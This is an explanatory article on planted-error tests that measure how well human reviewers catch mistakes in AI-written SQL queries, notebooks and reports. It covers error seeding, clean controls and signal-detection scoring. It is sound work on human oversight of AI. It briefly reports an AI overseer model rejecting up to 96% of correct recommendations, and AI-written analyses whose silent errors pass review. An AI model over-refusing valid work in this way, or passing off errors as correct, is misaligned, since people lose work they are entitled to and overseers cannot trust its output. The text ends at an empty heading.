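# Planted-error tests of how well people check AI-generated data analyses

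## What is a planted-error test of human review?

A planted-error test measures how well people check work they did not produce. The tester takes a set of finished pieces of work, confirms that they are correct, puts a known mistake into some of them, and gives the whole set to reviewers who do not know which pieces contain mistakes. Because the tester knows where the mistakes are, they can count how many the reviewers find and how often the reviewers object to correct work. The work here consists of data analyses by AI systems, in the form of database queries, notebooks (documents that mix code, its output and commentary) and written reports, which a person is meant to check before anyone acts on them.

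### From a question to a plausible answer

Organisations keep much of their data in databases made up of linked tables, which analysts query in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system turns a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) describes a commercial system of this kind under the pseudonym SQL-LLM. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The user types a question and chooses from the tables the system suggests. The software then builds a prompt from a description of the database, five to ten example questions with their queries, and the user's question. The model writes a query, and the software discards it if it does not run. Otherwise, the user can read and edit the query before running it to get a table of results.

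In tools that produce notebooks or reports, the model writes several steps of code, each using the output of the last, and then adds charts and a few paragraphs of explanation. A manager may see only a sentence like "returning customers spent 12% more this quarter", while the query that produced the number is several screens away.

The automatic check in SQL-LLM stops queries that the database cannot execute, but not queries that run and answer a slightly different question from the one asked. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave twelve questions to twenty people who knew SQL. Ten used SQL-LLM and ten wrote their queries by hand. One question asked how many authors in a database of books were named Adam. Four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query that searched for the letters "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and Ansel Adams. The query returned 39, which looks plausible,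 but the right answer was 21.

This is a silent error, meaning that the code runs without an error message and the result is plausible. Of the 65 wrong answers that the SQL-LLM users submitted, 34 were silent errors. Most of the others were failures that a user could see, such as an empty table or a timeout (one session accounts for 11 of the 65). Silent errors also made up 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote SQL by hand, so the problem is older than AI. But a person checking a generated query has to notice a wrong choice that they didn't make themselves. The study was small, and its questions came with hints that named the relevant columns. A newer model would probably get more of the twelve questions right, but its remaining errors would be no easier to see.

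### Why ordinary work does not reveal the misses

Suppose a reviewer looks at 200 AI-written analyses in a month and sends back 6, each time with good reason. If 8 of the 200 were wrong, the reviewer caught three quarters of the mistakes, but if 60 were wrong, the reviewer caught only one in ten. The month's records would look the same in both cases. In ordinary work nobody knows the total number of wrong analyses, because finding them was the reviewer's job. A silent error that gets past review may be discovered months later, when two figures fail to match, or never.

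Reviewers' own confidence is a poor substitute for the missing number. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of eleven participants thinking aloud as they worked, and participants' positive remarks during a task did not reliably predict whether their answer was right.

A test with known mistakes supplies the total. Take an invented example with 100 analyses, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
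|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong analysis | 12 (catches) | 8 (misses) | 20 |
| Correct analysis | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |

A catch is a wrong analysis that the reviewer flags as wrong, a miss is a wrong analysis that the reviewer doesn't flag, and a false alarm is a correct analysis that the reviewer flags. The catch rate is the share of wrong analyses that the reviewer flags, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct analyses that the reviewer flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The base rate, which doesn't depend on the reviewer, is the share of all the reviewed analyses that are wrong, here 20%.

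The 80 correct analyses are clean controls. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would seem to have perfect detection, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a paper on how organisations can preserve their staff's ability to check automated work. Smaller differences in readiness to object can also distort the results. In their mathematical model, checkers who tolerate false alarms on 5% of correct items detect 50.0% of errors. The same checkers, with the same skill, detect 78.9% if they tolerate false alarms on 20%. These figures are calculated from chosen parameters, not measured, but they show how much a catch rate can change when only the readiness to object changes. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell wrong from right as sensitivity (d') and the readiness to object as the criterion.

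### Where the known mistakes come from

Researchers can count the mistakes reviewers miss by planting mistakes, collecting ones that an AI system made by itself, or rechecking finished work for mistakes that reviewers overlooked.

To plant an error, a tester takes an analysis that someone has checked and found correct and introduces a mistake, for instance by altering a condition in the query. The tester then knows what the mistake is, where it is and what the correct version looks like, and can decide how many mistakes of each kind to include. The tester can also show the faulty version to some reviewers and the correct version to others, so that a difference in their objections must come from the mistake rather than from the analysis being hard to read.

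Planting errors also saves work when natural errors are rare. If an AI system gets 2% of its analyses wrong, a tester needs to check about 5,000 of them to find 100 natural errors, and even more if the system is more accurate. Gan and Gan recommend planted errors for this situation. They add that any such test measures only how well people detect the classes of error that the tester planted, so those classes should be the ones the organisation most needs its people to find. A planted-error test also doesn't measure how often the AI system makes mistakes or what kinds it makes. How closely planted errors resemble the ones AI systems make is contested.

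Testing reviewers on natural errors avoids that last worry. The tester runs an AI system on many questions and has experts work out which answers are wrong. The mistakes are then real and occur in roughly the proportions found in practice. But the experts can label only the mistakes they recognise. If they miss a silent error, the answer containing it becomes a clean control, and a reviewer who spots the error is scored as raising a false alarm.

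This is a practical problem even where an official answer key exists. Ipeirotis and Zheng took their twelve questions from BIRD, a public benchmark that pairs questions with correct queries. When they audited the twelve official answers, they found that one belonged to a different question and another conflicted with the participants' hint over whether an author with a hyphenated first name beginning with Adam counts as "named Adam". They corrected the mismatched answer before grading. Grading the Adam question by the hint instead of the official answer would have widened the accuracy gap between the two groups from about 18 percentage points to about 22. They cite earlier research that found 5% to 40% of BIRD's official queries were wrong, depending on the subject area. Planting errors has a smaller version of the same weakness, since the tester has to be right that the original was correct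 before changing it.

An audit examines work that has already gone through ordinary review. Someone with more time or better information rechecks a sample and counts the remaining mistakes. This is the most direct evidence about real reviewers, because they worked under their usual conditions and no tester arranged anything. But an audit doesn't automatically give a catch rate, because it counts the mistakes reviewers missed and not necessarily those they caught. In the SQL-LLM study, Ipeirotis and Zheng graded every final query after the sessions had ended and found 65 wrong answers. Their logs did not keep the model's first draft from before the user edited it, so the number of model mistakes that users found and fixed is unknown. To get a catch rate from an audit, an organisation would have to store the AI's draft, the reviewer's verdict and the auditor's verdict for each item. Even then,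 the auditor may overlook the same mistake as the reviewer and record a wrong analysis as correct.

### The origin in software testing

Programmers were planting errors half a century before anyone reviewed AI-written queries. In the early 1970s, Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* described a scheme called "bebugging". A system inserts random errors into a program, keeps a hidden record of where they are, and leaves the programmer to find them. The rate at which the programmer removes these known errors gives an estimate of the rate at which he removes unknown ones. Weinberg wanted to train and motivate programmers and to cure them of overconfidence. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system whose designers had used a similar method to keep operators alert at their radar screens. The method began as a test of vigilance and only later became a way to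 estimate how many faults remain in a program.

The later use relies on simple arithmetic. Cameron's lecture notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (2013) define the effectiveness of testing as the number of planted faults found so far divided by the number planted, where the testers do not know that any were planted. Suppose the testers find 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 faults that nobody planted. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, those 40 are 80% of the natural faults, so there are 50 in total and 10 are still in the program. Cameron states that the planted faults must be representative of the actual ones. If they are easier to find, more than 10 natural faults remain, and the calculation cannot be used to detect this.

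Mutation testing is a related technique that plants faults in a program to judge its automated tests. It grew out of an idea in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, where DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued that tests which uncover simple errors are in many cases also good at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect, and it is why a tester might hope to learn something general from small artificial faults. Zhu, Hall and May explain the method in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A "mutant" is a copy of the program with one planted fault, and the tests "kill" it if its output differs from the original's on at least one test case. The score is the percentage of mutants killed, excluding any that behave exactly like the original. This exclusion matters for data analyses too, because editing a query in a way that never changes its answer does not plant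 a mistake.

The comparison with mutation testing has limits. An automated test detects a mutant by comparing its output with the original program's, while a human reviewer sees only one version and has to judge it against the question. A fixed set of tests also produces the same result every time, whereas people get tired or guess. The coupling effect is a claim about test cases and may well not hold for people, since a reviewer who always notices a missing condition in a query might never ask whether the query measures the right thing.

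### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

How well people can check AI output has become a legal matter as well as a practical one. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sets special duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as it stood in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override its output and stop it. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training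 and authority.

These duties cover only part of the data analysis that people now check. A tool that drafts sales figures would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk class, while one that ranks job applicants would fall inside it. Even where the duties apply, Article 14 contains no test of whether overseers can find a mistake. Gan and Gan observe that the Act also does not specify how overseers keep up their competence once AI does the routine work. They cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance. The study cannot show whether the fall came from lost skill, reduced effort or a different mix of patients, but it is reason enough not to assume that overseers stay as competent as they were when appointed. Nuclear regulation in the United States is stricter, requiring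 licensed reactor operators to pass an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists error detection among the ways human oversight can be effective, along with taking over when the system fails and combining human and machine judgment to do better than either alone. A planted-error test mainly measures error detection, or whether the overseer notices that an output is wrong. An overseer who notices an error still needs the authority and means to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

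There is no settled way for a regulator to check human oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two approaches. An auditor can work through a checklist, asking for example whether the overseer is trained and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers for a set period and record whether they detect erroneous outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is easy to apply but can certify an arrangement that catches no errors. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for proof of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

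European standards bodies are now writing technical specifications for putting these requirements into practice. The draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a clause on testing for automation bias. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft in August and set a deadline of 7 October 2026 for public comments.

The main objection to empirical testing is that it takes a lot of resources. Langer and colleagues point out that it requires people trained in experimental methods, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that nobody has established how often to repeat a test after the staff or the AI system changes. They also note that some requirements have no agreed right answer. For example, fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so a tester cannot plant an "unfair" output that everyone would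 accept as a mistake. Data analysis is easier to test because some errors are indisputable. In a count of people with the first name Adam, reviewers may disagree about whether to include a hyphenated name, but including Douglas Adams would clearly be wrong.

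## How is an error planted in a query or notebook?

Changing a line of SQL to plant an error takes a few seconds, but the work before and after the edit is slow. The tester first has to make sure the original analysis is right, then update everything that depended on the old result to agree with the new one.

### Finding an analysis that is correct

The tester starts with a question that has one right answer and works out that answer before looking at the AI system's query, since anyone who reads the query first is likely to repeat its mistake. One person's answer may not be enough. In *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote queries for 212 of the questions that people had asked about a company's data. Even when the experts had a short note stating the company rule that applied, 16% of their queries gave a different result from the reference answer. A second person should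 answer the question separately, and the tester should drop the question if the two can't agree on what it means.

In *NL2SQL-BUGs*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) followed roughly this routine to assemble a collection of right and wrong queries for testing error detection. Two doctoral students checked the official answers in BIRD, first separately and then together, and removed the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for mistakes in BIRD's answers, then checked the answers it flagged by hand. They confirmed 106 wrong answers, 6.9% of the set.

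Next the tester compares the AI's result with the independent answer and also reads the code, because a faulty query can return the right figure by luck. If another AI model does this check, it may pass an answer that is already wrong. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested an automated checker by planting 480 errors, 60 of each of eight kinds, in answers that GPT-5.4 had judged correct. They later relabelled the same pool of answers with a rebuilt version of that judge. Of the 1,430 answers that both versions labelled, the rebuilt judge changed 114 from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. Any of those 18 could have been used as a "correct" starting point despite already containing a mistake. A reviewer who found that original mistake might then get credit for catching a planted error they had missed.

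### Choosing a mistake that AI systems make

There are hundreds of ways to break a query, but AI systems would rarely produce most of them, so published counts of failures help in choosing which errors to plant. Liao and colleagues sorted 982 failed queries from one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, by their main fault. In 54.6% the fault was a wrong or missing filter, the condition that selects which rows to count. Another 14.4% covered the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit, and 10.0% combined the rows wrongly, for instance by using the wrong denominator. In *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark that covers several dialects of SQL, errors in filters and values were also one of the two most common classes in most dialects, along with references to the wrong tables or columns.

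The 999 wrong queries in *NL2SQL-BUGs* have a different mix of errors, with wrong columns and wrong tables more common than wrong conditions. Older models wrote these queries to answer questions about public databases, where company rules probably matter less. Because the mix varies this much, a tester who can collect failures from the AI system the reviewers use should rely on those instead of a published list.

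Venkat and Anjali describe how to make each of their eight kinds of edit, such as moving a date in a filter by one year, swapping a sum for an average, reversing a sort order, or leaving out half the rows. Each edit changes one thing, so the tester knows exactly what a reviewer should find. At least one kind would not suit a test of people, because it changes a table's name to one that doesn't exist. In ordinary use, that query would fail with an error message before anyone reviewed it.

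### The orders-and-payments example

Suppose a small shop has three orders, of 100, 50 and 200. The customer with the last order paid in two instalments, of 120 and 80, so the payments table has four rows. The manager asks for the total value of the orders that customers have paid for, and will hire a temporary packer if it is above 400. The AI system writes this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS paid_order_value
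FROM orders AS o
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM payments AS p
  WHERE p.order_id = o.order_id
);
```

The condition keeps every order that has at least one payment, and keeps it once. All three orders qualify, so the query returns 350, which the tester can confirm by hand. To plant an error, the tester replaces the condition with a join:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS paid_order_value
FROM orders AS o
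JOIN payments AS p ON p.order_id = o.order_id;
```

A join pairs each order with each of its payments, so the database now adds up the second column of this table:

| Order | Order amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 200 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 80 |

The result is 550, because the last order counts twice. The manager hires a packer the shop doesn't need.

A reviewer could notice this in the code, the row count or the total. The query joins two tables and then sums a column from the one whose rows may repeat. The SQL alone doesn't show that they do repeat, so the reviewer has to know that customers can pay in instalments or check the payments table. The join itself isn't wrong, since summing the payments over the same four rows gives the right answer, 350. The join produces four rows from three orders, but the reviewer sees this only if the notebook prints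 the row count, and this query returns a single number. The total, 550, is 200 more than the customers have paid.

If a join counts orders with two payments twice, anyone can catch the error among three orders by adding up the amounts. With 40,000 orders, one in twenty of which has a second payment, the total would be about 5% too high, and a reviewer might think it was just a good month. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates*, a help page for its Looker reporting software, shows the same error with orders and the items in them, where the join raises the total from 124.84 to 223.44. Looker can prevent the error by counting each order once, if an analyst has told it which column identifies an order. Testers whose reviewers use such a tool should plant a different error, because the software would usually stop the AI system from making this one.

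The help page, which is about wrong totals, also contains a natural error. It lists the third order as 50.36 in its first tables and 50.26 in a later one. A tester can likewise miss a similar error in an analysis that is supposed to be correct.

A planted error can also leave the result correct on the data at hand. Someone who notices the duplicated order might try to repair the query by writing `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, which adds each different amount once. In the shop this returns the correct total, 350, because the three amounts happen to differ. In Google Cloud's example two orders have the same total, and the same repair would give 74.48 instead of 124.84. Liu and colleagues classify such a query as wrong even when its current result is right. A tester has to decide before scoring whether to do the same, because a reviewer who objects to `DISTINCT` here has found a real flaw in the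 code even though the total is correct.

### Leaving something out

Adding a join puts something on the page that a reviewer can question. An error of omission takes something away. Suppose the shop has a fourth order, of 80, which the customer paid for and then cancelled, and the refund is in a separate table. The shop doesn't count cancelled orders, so the correct query has one more condition:

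```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS paid_order_value
FROM orders AS o
WHERE o.status <> 'cancelled'
  AND EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM payments AS p
    WHERE p.order_id = o.order_id
  );
```

The right answer is still 350. If the tester deletes the condition on `status`, the query returns 430, and the manager again hires the packer. The remaining query was correct when there were only three orders. This error leaves far fewer clues than the join does.

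| Where the reviewer looks | Added join (three orders, result 550) | Missing filter (four orders, result 430) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A join, then a sum over a column whose rows may repeat | Nothing that looks wrong |
| Row count | Four rows from three orders | Four rows from four orders |
| Total | 200 more than the customers paid | Equal to what the customers paid |
| Knowledge needed | Some orders have two payments | Cancelled orders exist, and the shop excludes them |

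Comparing the total with the payments table reveals the faulty join but not the missing filter, because the payments table also includes the 80. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), a paper on AI agents that query company databases, recommends explicit checks, knowledge of the business or comparison with a trusted figure to catch results distorted by a missing condition. In the shop example, a reviewer would have to notice the `status` column in the orders table and ask what it was for.

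Omissions have also been the hardest planted errors for AI reviewers to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The reviewers were AI models and two commercial review tools, with no people among them. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the passages that described registering the study in advance and confirmed that every measure had been reported. None of the systems' reviews raised the possibility of unreported measures.

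This evidence is suggestive, but weaker than it sounds. Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the share of omissions that the systems missed is unknown. An AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions. Nobody assessed the flaws that the papers already had, so nobody knows how many of the best system's 512 comments were correct. It is also debatable whether leaving out those statements is an error, since honest authors do it too.

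An omission is probably easier to find when the question states the missing condition. Liu and colleagues asked six AI models of the GPT-4o generation to name the fault in queries that other AI systems had got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the fault 71% of the time when the question stated the missing condition, its best result for any kind of error, but never when the condition was only implied. GPT-4o's rates were 67% and 14%. These models are old, and people may behave differently, but the likely reason applies to people as well. If the manager had written "leave out cancelled orders", a reviewer could check the query against the request. The tester can therefore make an omission easier or harder to find by putting the rule in the question or in a company document that the reviewer has to consult.

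If the rule that an error breaks appears nowhere, reviewers have to guess it, and those who miss the error may still have checked carefully. The experts who worked on the 212 *EntSQL* questions matched the reference answer 33.5% of the time when they had only the question and a description of the database, and 84.0% of the time when they had a note of the relevant rule.

Venkat and Anjali describe a case of this kind from an organisation's records of hazardous materials. A user asked how much water the organisation used each year. The AI system added up the weights of stored products containing water, but the organisation's expert meant the water in products issued to staff. The system used tables that existed and added correctly, and nobody could have shown from the records alone that the answer was wrong. A tester could plant this error fairly only if the reviewers also had the expert's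 definition.

In other cases, the question's ordinary wording is ambiguous. One question in Spider, another public text-to-SQL benchmark, asks which countries are larger than "any country in Europe". The official query finds countries larger than the smallest European one. Liu and colleagues count that as an error and compare with the largest instead. Most readers would agree with them, but in SQL the keyword `ANY` means "at least one". A tester who planted either reading as an error would partly be measuring how reviewers understand English, so the question is better left out of the test.

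### Rerunning the code and rewriting the text

Once the code contains the mistake, the tester runs the notebook again from the top, because later steps use the changed result. In the shop's notebook, the average paid order would change from 116.67 to 137.50 after the join, and a chart would change too. The tester should also check that the result has changed, since replacing `COUNT` with `COUNT DISTINCT` has no effect on a column without repeated values.

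The explanation then has to change too. Suppose the original report said that the three paid orders came to 350, too little to justify a packer. If the tester changes only the table, the text still gives 350 beside a result of 550, and a reviewer can catch the mismatch without reading any code, so the test would measure proofreading. Changing the total in the text isn't enough either. "Three paid orders, worth 550 in total and 137.50 on average" doesn't add up, since three times 137.50 is 412.50. It is safer to have the AI system rewrite the explanation from the new output, as Venkat and Anjali did after running each altered query. For one of their eight kinds of error, they deliberately created a mismatch by changing a number in the answer to one that the query had never returned. This is a legitimate thing to test if the tester intends it and scores it separately.

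Editing by hand can leave other traces. Many notebooks number their cells in the order in which someone last ran them, so a single rerun cell stands out. A comment such as "exclude cancelled orders" may survive above the place where the filter used to be. A tester may insert a lower-case line into a query written in capitals. Reviewers who learn to spot these traces will catch planted errors in a way that wouldn't help them at work. Rewriting only the faulty versions can also create a difference in style. Venkat and Anjali used the original answers as controls, but a model had rewritten the text of most of the altered ones. Having the same model rewrite the controls from their own correct results would remove that difference.

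The mistake may also have to appear in records that reviewers see only if they ask. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether an auditor could detect bad practice in projects completed by AI scientist systems, which run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them with little or no human help. The bad practices included data leakage, where a model trains on the data later used to test it, which inflates its score, and metric misuse, where the chosen measure of success flatters the result. The systems had rarely or never committed either fault by themselves, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs of the run to match. They collected 200 projects for each fault, half with it and half without.

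The auditor here was also an AI model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the study doesn't directly measure how well people do. Given only the paper, the model was right about data leakage 45.5% of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 80.0% of the time. For metric misuse, the figures were 49.0% and 73.5%. In a planted-error test, the tester therefore has to give reviewers the same files they would have at work. A manager who reads only the paragraph about paid orders has almost no chance of catching the missing filter, however attentive they are. The logs also have to be convincing, because training on the test data usually raises the test score, and a careful auditor would be suspicious of an edited log in which the score stayed the same.

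### Checking that the error matters and how hard it is

The tester checks that the planted error would change what someone does, because a reviewer may sensibly let a harmless slip pass. In the shop example, the two errors raise the total from 350 to 430 and 550, both above the manager's limit of 400. If the limit were 600, all three totals would lead to the same decision, and the tester would need a different error or a different question. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors that AI models inserted in scientific papers, similarly requires each error to invalidate one of the paper's claims.

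The tester then tries the material on a few people who will not take part in the real test. The first attempt is often too easy. AI models found Litvak's first set of errors so readily that the set couldn't separate good reviewers from bad ones, and Litvak got harder errors partly by deleting text. In *FLAWS*, a filter for invalid errors removed only about 1% of the candidates, while filters for easy ones removed far more. After filtering, 1,560 of the 4,025 candidates from one AI model remained, and 632 of the 9,154 from another.

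Filtering of this kind partly determines the result. The final catch rate will be low if the tester throws out every error that the pilot reviewers catch, however skilled the final reviewers are, and high if the tester keeps only glaring errors. In Venkat and Anjali's test, the automated checker stopped a larger share of the planted errors than of the mistakes its model had made on its own. A reader can interpret a catch rate only if the tester sets the rule for dropping items beforehand and reports how many were dropped at each stage, as *FLAWS* does.

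Testers can grade errors by difficulty instead of discarding them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has an AI model insert errors at three levels, subtle, clear and blatant. The levels are comparable only within one type of error, so a "subtle" numerical slip may be much easier to find than a "subtle" mathematical one. For the join, the tester can grade the error by the number of orders with second payments in the period the question covers, because the total gets further from the correct figure as that number rises.

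### Clean controls and who sees which version

The test also includes the correct version as a control for the faulty one, because a checker may withhold an answer even without the planted error. Venkat and Anjali's automated checker could withhold answers it rated as doubtful. It withheld 45 of the 60 answers in which they had planted a wrong aggregate, such as an average in place of a sum, but it had already withheld 23 of those 60 before they planted the error. Of the 37 answers it had originally let through, it withheld 26 once they contained the error.

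*Auditing AI peer reviewers* puts four versions of each paper through review, one clean and three with errors. That is acceptable with AI reviewers that start each review afresh. A person who has seen both 350 and 550 for the same shop knows that one of them is wrong, and will probably compare the two queries until the difference turns up. So each person should see only one version. With three analyses and three versions of each, the tester can divide the reviewers into three groups:

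| | Analysis 1 | Analysis 2 | Analysis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Correct | Added join | Missing filter |
| Group B | Added join | Missing filter | Correct |
| Group C | Missing filter | Correct | Added join |

Every version gets reviewed, and no reviewer sees the same analysis twice. The tester assigns people to the groups at random so that the most experienced don't all end up in one. Two thirds of the analyses each person sees are wrong, far more than most people would expect at work, so the tester adds others that are correct in every group.

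Each faulty version should contain only one planted error if reviewers answer just "right" or "wrong". If a query has both an added join and a missing filter, the tester can't tell from a "wrong" which of them the reviewer noticed. Litvak could put ten errors in a paper because the reviewers wrote comments, and a judge could match each comment to an error. Reviewers in the same office can talk to each other, so the tester should run all the groups at the same time or ask everyone not to discuss the analyses until the last person has finished.

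## How is detection scored?

Reviewers mark each analysis "right" or "wrong", and the tester has a list of which ones really were wrong. The catch rate, the share of wrong analyses that reviewers marked "wrong", is a poor summary on its own because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%.

### What a catch rate leaves out

A checker can catch nearly every error by rejecting nearly everything, and one AI model came close to doing this in an experiment on AI overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all the user's criteria or broke one. The models always had the customer review that exposed the mistake, but the assistant's account of how carefully it had checked its work varied. The models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations however detailed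 the account was. But when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. One model, qwen3-next-80b, would look like an excellent checker from its catch rate alone, but its share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people.

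The AI reviewers that Litvak tested on psychology papers are hard to rank for the same reason. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught the most planted errors may just have flagged more overall. The systems together caught more errors than any one of them, but pooling can only raise the catch rate, and it can raise the false alarm rate too. Suppose two people each catch 70% of wrong analyses and object to 20% of correct ones, their mistakes are unrelated, and an analysis is sent back if either objects. Together they catch 91% of the wrong analyses, but they also send back 36% of the correct ones.

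A published "false-positive rate" may not be the false-alarm rate. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, it means the share of a reviewer's comments on clean papers that a panel judged clearly false. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5 made fewer false comments on machine-learning papers (9 instead of 12), but its total comments fell from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%. The false-alarm rate counts analyses instead of comments, so it does not depend on how many comments the reviewer writes.

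Comments are harder to score than verdicts because a reviewer can make any number of them. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a count of mistakes in published AI papers, describes two separate tests of an AI checker. People first checked 316 possible mistakes that it had flagged in 60 papers, to see how many were real. The researchers then planted 90 errors in 15 papers to see what share the checker found. A tester working with data analyses can avoid much of the difficulty of scoring comments by asking for one verdict on each analysis and letting reviewers add comments.

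### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using signal detection theory to separate how well overseers detect errors from how readily they report them. The theory assumes that every analysis gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong, such as a total that seems high, because even correct code can look odd. The amounts of evidence from correct and wrong analyses form two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for wrong analyses centred higher. The reviewer reports an error when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

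Nobody can observe the curves, but the catch rate and false-alarm rate are enough to calculate both quantities. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(p) is the point with a share p of the curve below it, in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Put the centre of the correct analyses at 0 and the threshold at k. The reviewer flags the correct analyses that lie above k, so z(false-alarm rate) = −k. The wrong analyses have their centre at d', so z(catch rate) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other gives:

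d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The midpoint is at d'/2, so the criterion is k − d'/2, which works out as:

c = −(z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models decide to act, uses the same two formulas. A reviewer who guesses flags wrong and correct analyses equally often and has a d' of 0. A positive c belongs to someone who needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative c to someone who objects readily. Here are two invented reviewers:

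| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 50% |
| z(catch rate) | 0.524 | 1.282 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.842 | 0.000 |
| d' | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.64 |

The strict reviewer catches more errors but is slightly worse at telling wrong analyses from correct ones. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how common errors are and how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If 20 of 100 analyses are wrong, the lenient reviewer misses 6 errors and objects to 16 correct analyses, while the strict one misses 2 and objects to 40. The strict reviewer therefore has 4 fewer misses and 24 more false alarms, which is better overall if a miss does more than six times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 2 in 100 analyses were wrong, a miss would have to do more than 70 times as much harm.

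An organisation can also calculate the d' its checkers need to reach a target. In the model by Gan and Gan, checkers with a d' of 1.645 catch 50.0% of errors with 5% false alarms or 78.9% with 20%, depending on their threshold. To catch 90% with 5% false alarms, they would need a d' of 2.93. Changing the threshold doesn't change d', so they would need more skill or better evidence.

If the reviewers also have an automated checker, Gan and Gan recommend testing the same people with and without it. Under their model, the squares of d' add up when two sources of evidence are independent, so the reviewers' squared d' with the checker minus their squared d' without it measures what the checker contributes. The tester can compare this difference with the square of the checker's own d' on the same cases. If the difference is smaller, either the checker's evidence overlaps with the reviewers' or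 they do not use it fully, perhaps because they defer to the checker.

All of this assumes that the two curves have the same width. To check, the tester can ask for ratings from "certainly right" to "certainly wrong" and calculate both rates at several cut-offs, first counting only "certainly wrong" as a flag, then also "probably wrong", and so on. If the curves are equally wide, every cut-off gives about the same d'. If d' rises or falls steadily across the cut-offs, Gan and Gan advise replacing it with an index that allows for unequal widths.

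Perfect scores cause a different problem, since z(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number of wrong analyses, and does the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to score how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, a reviewer who catches 10 errors out of 10 gets a rate of 95.5%, and one who catches 100 out of 100 gets 99.5%, so d' depends heavily on the length of the test when scores are near perfect. The experiment by Chen and colleagues had about 285 wrong recommendations at each level of detail. With the detailed account, the models caught all of them and d' was 2.66. One miss would have lowered it to about 2.3. Their finding that d' hardly changed therefore depends on very few misses, whereas the rise in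 false alarms is clear.

The participants who judged their teammates could also answer "not sure", and the researchers excluded those answers when calculating sensitivity. In a test of reviewers, that would inflate the score of anyone who answers "not sure" whenever an analysis is hard. It is probably better to treat "not sure" as it would be treated at work, so that it counts as a flag if the analysis would go to a colleague for a second look.

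### How many analyses a test needs

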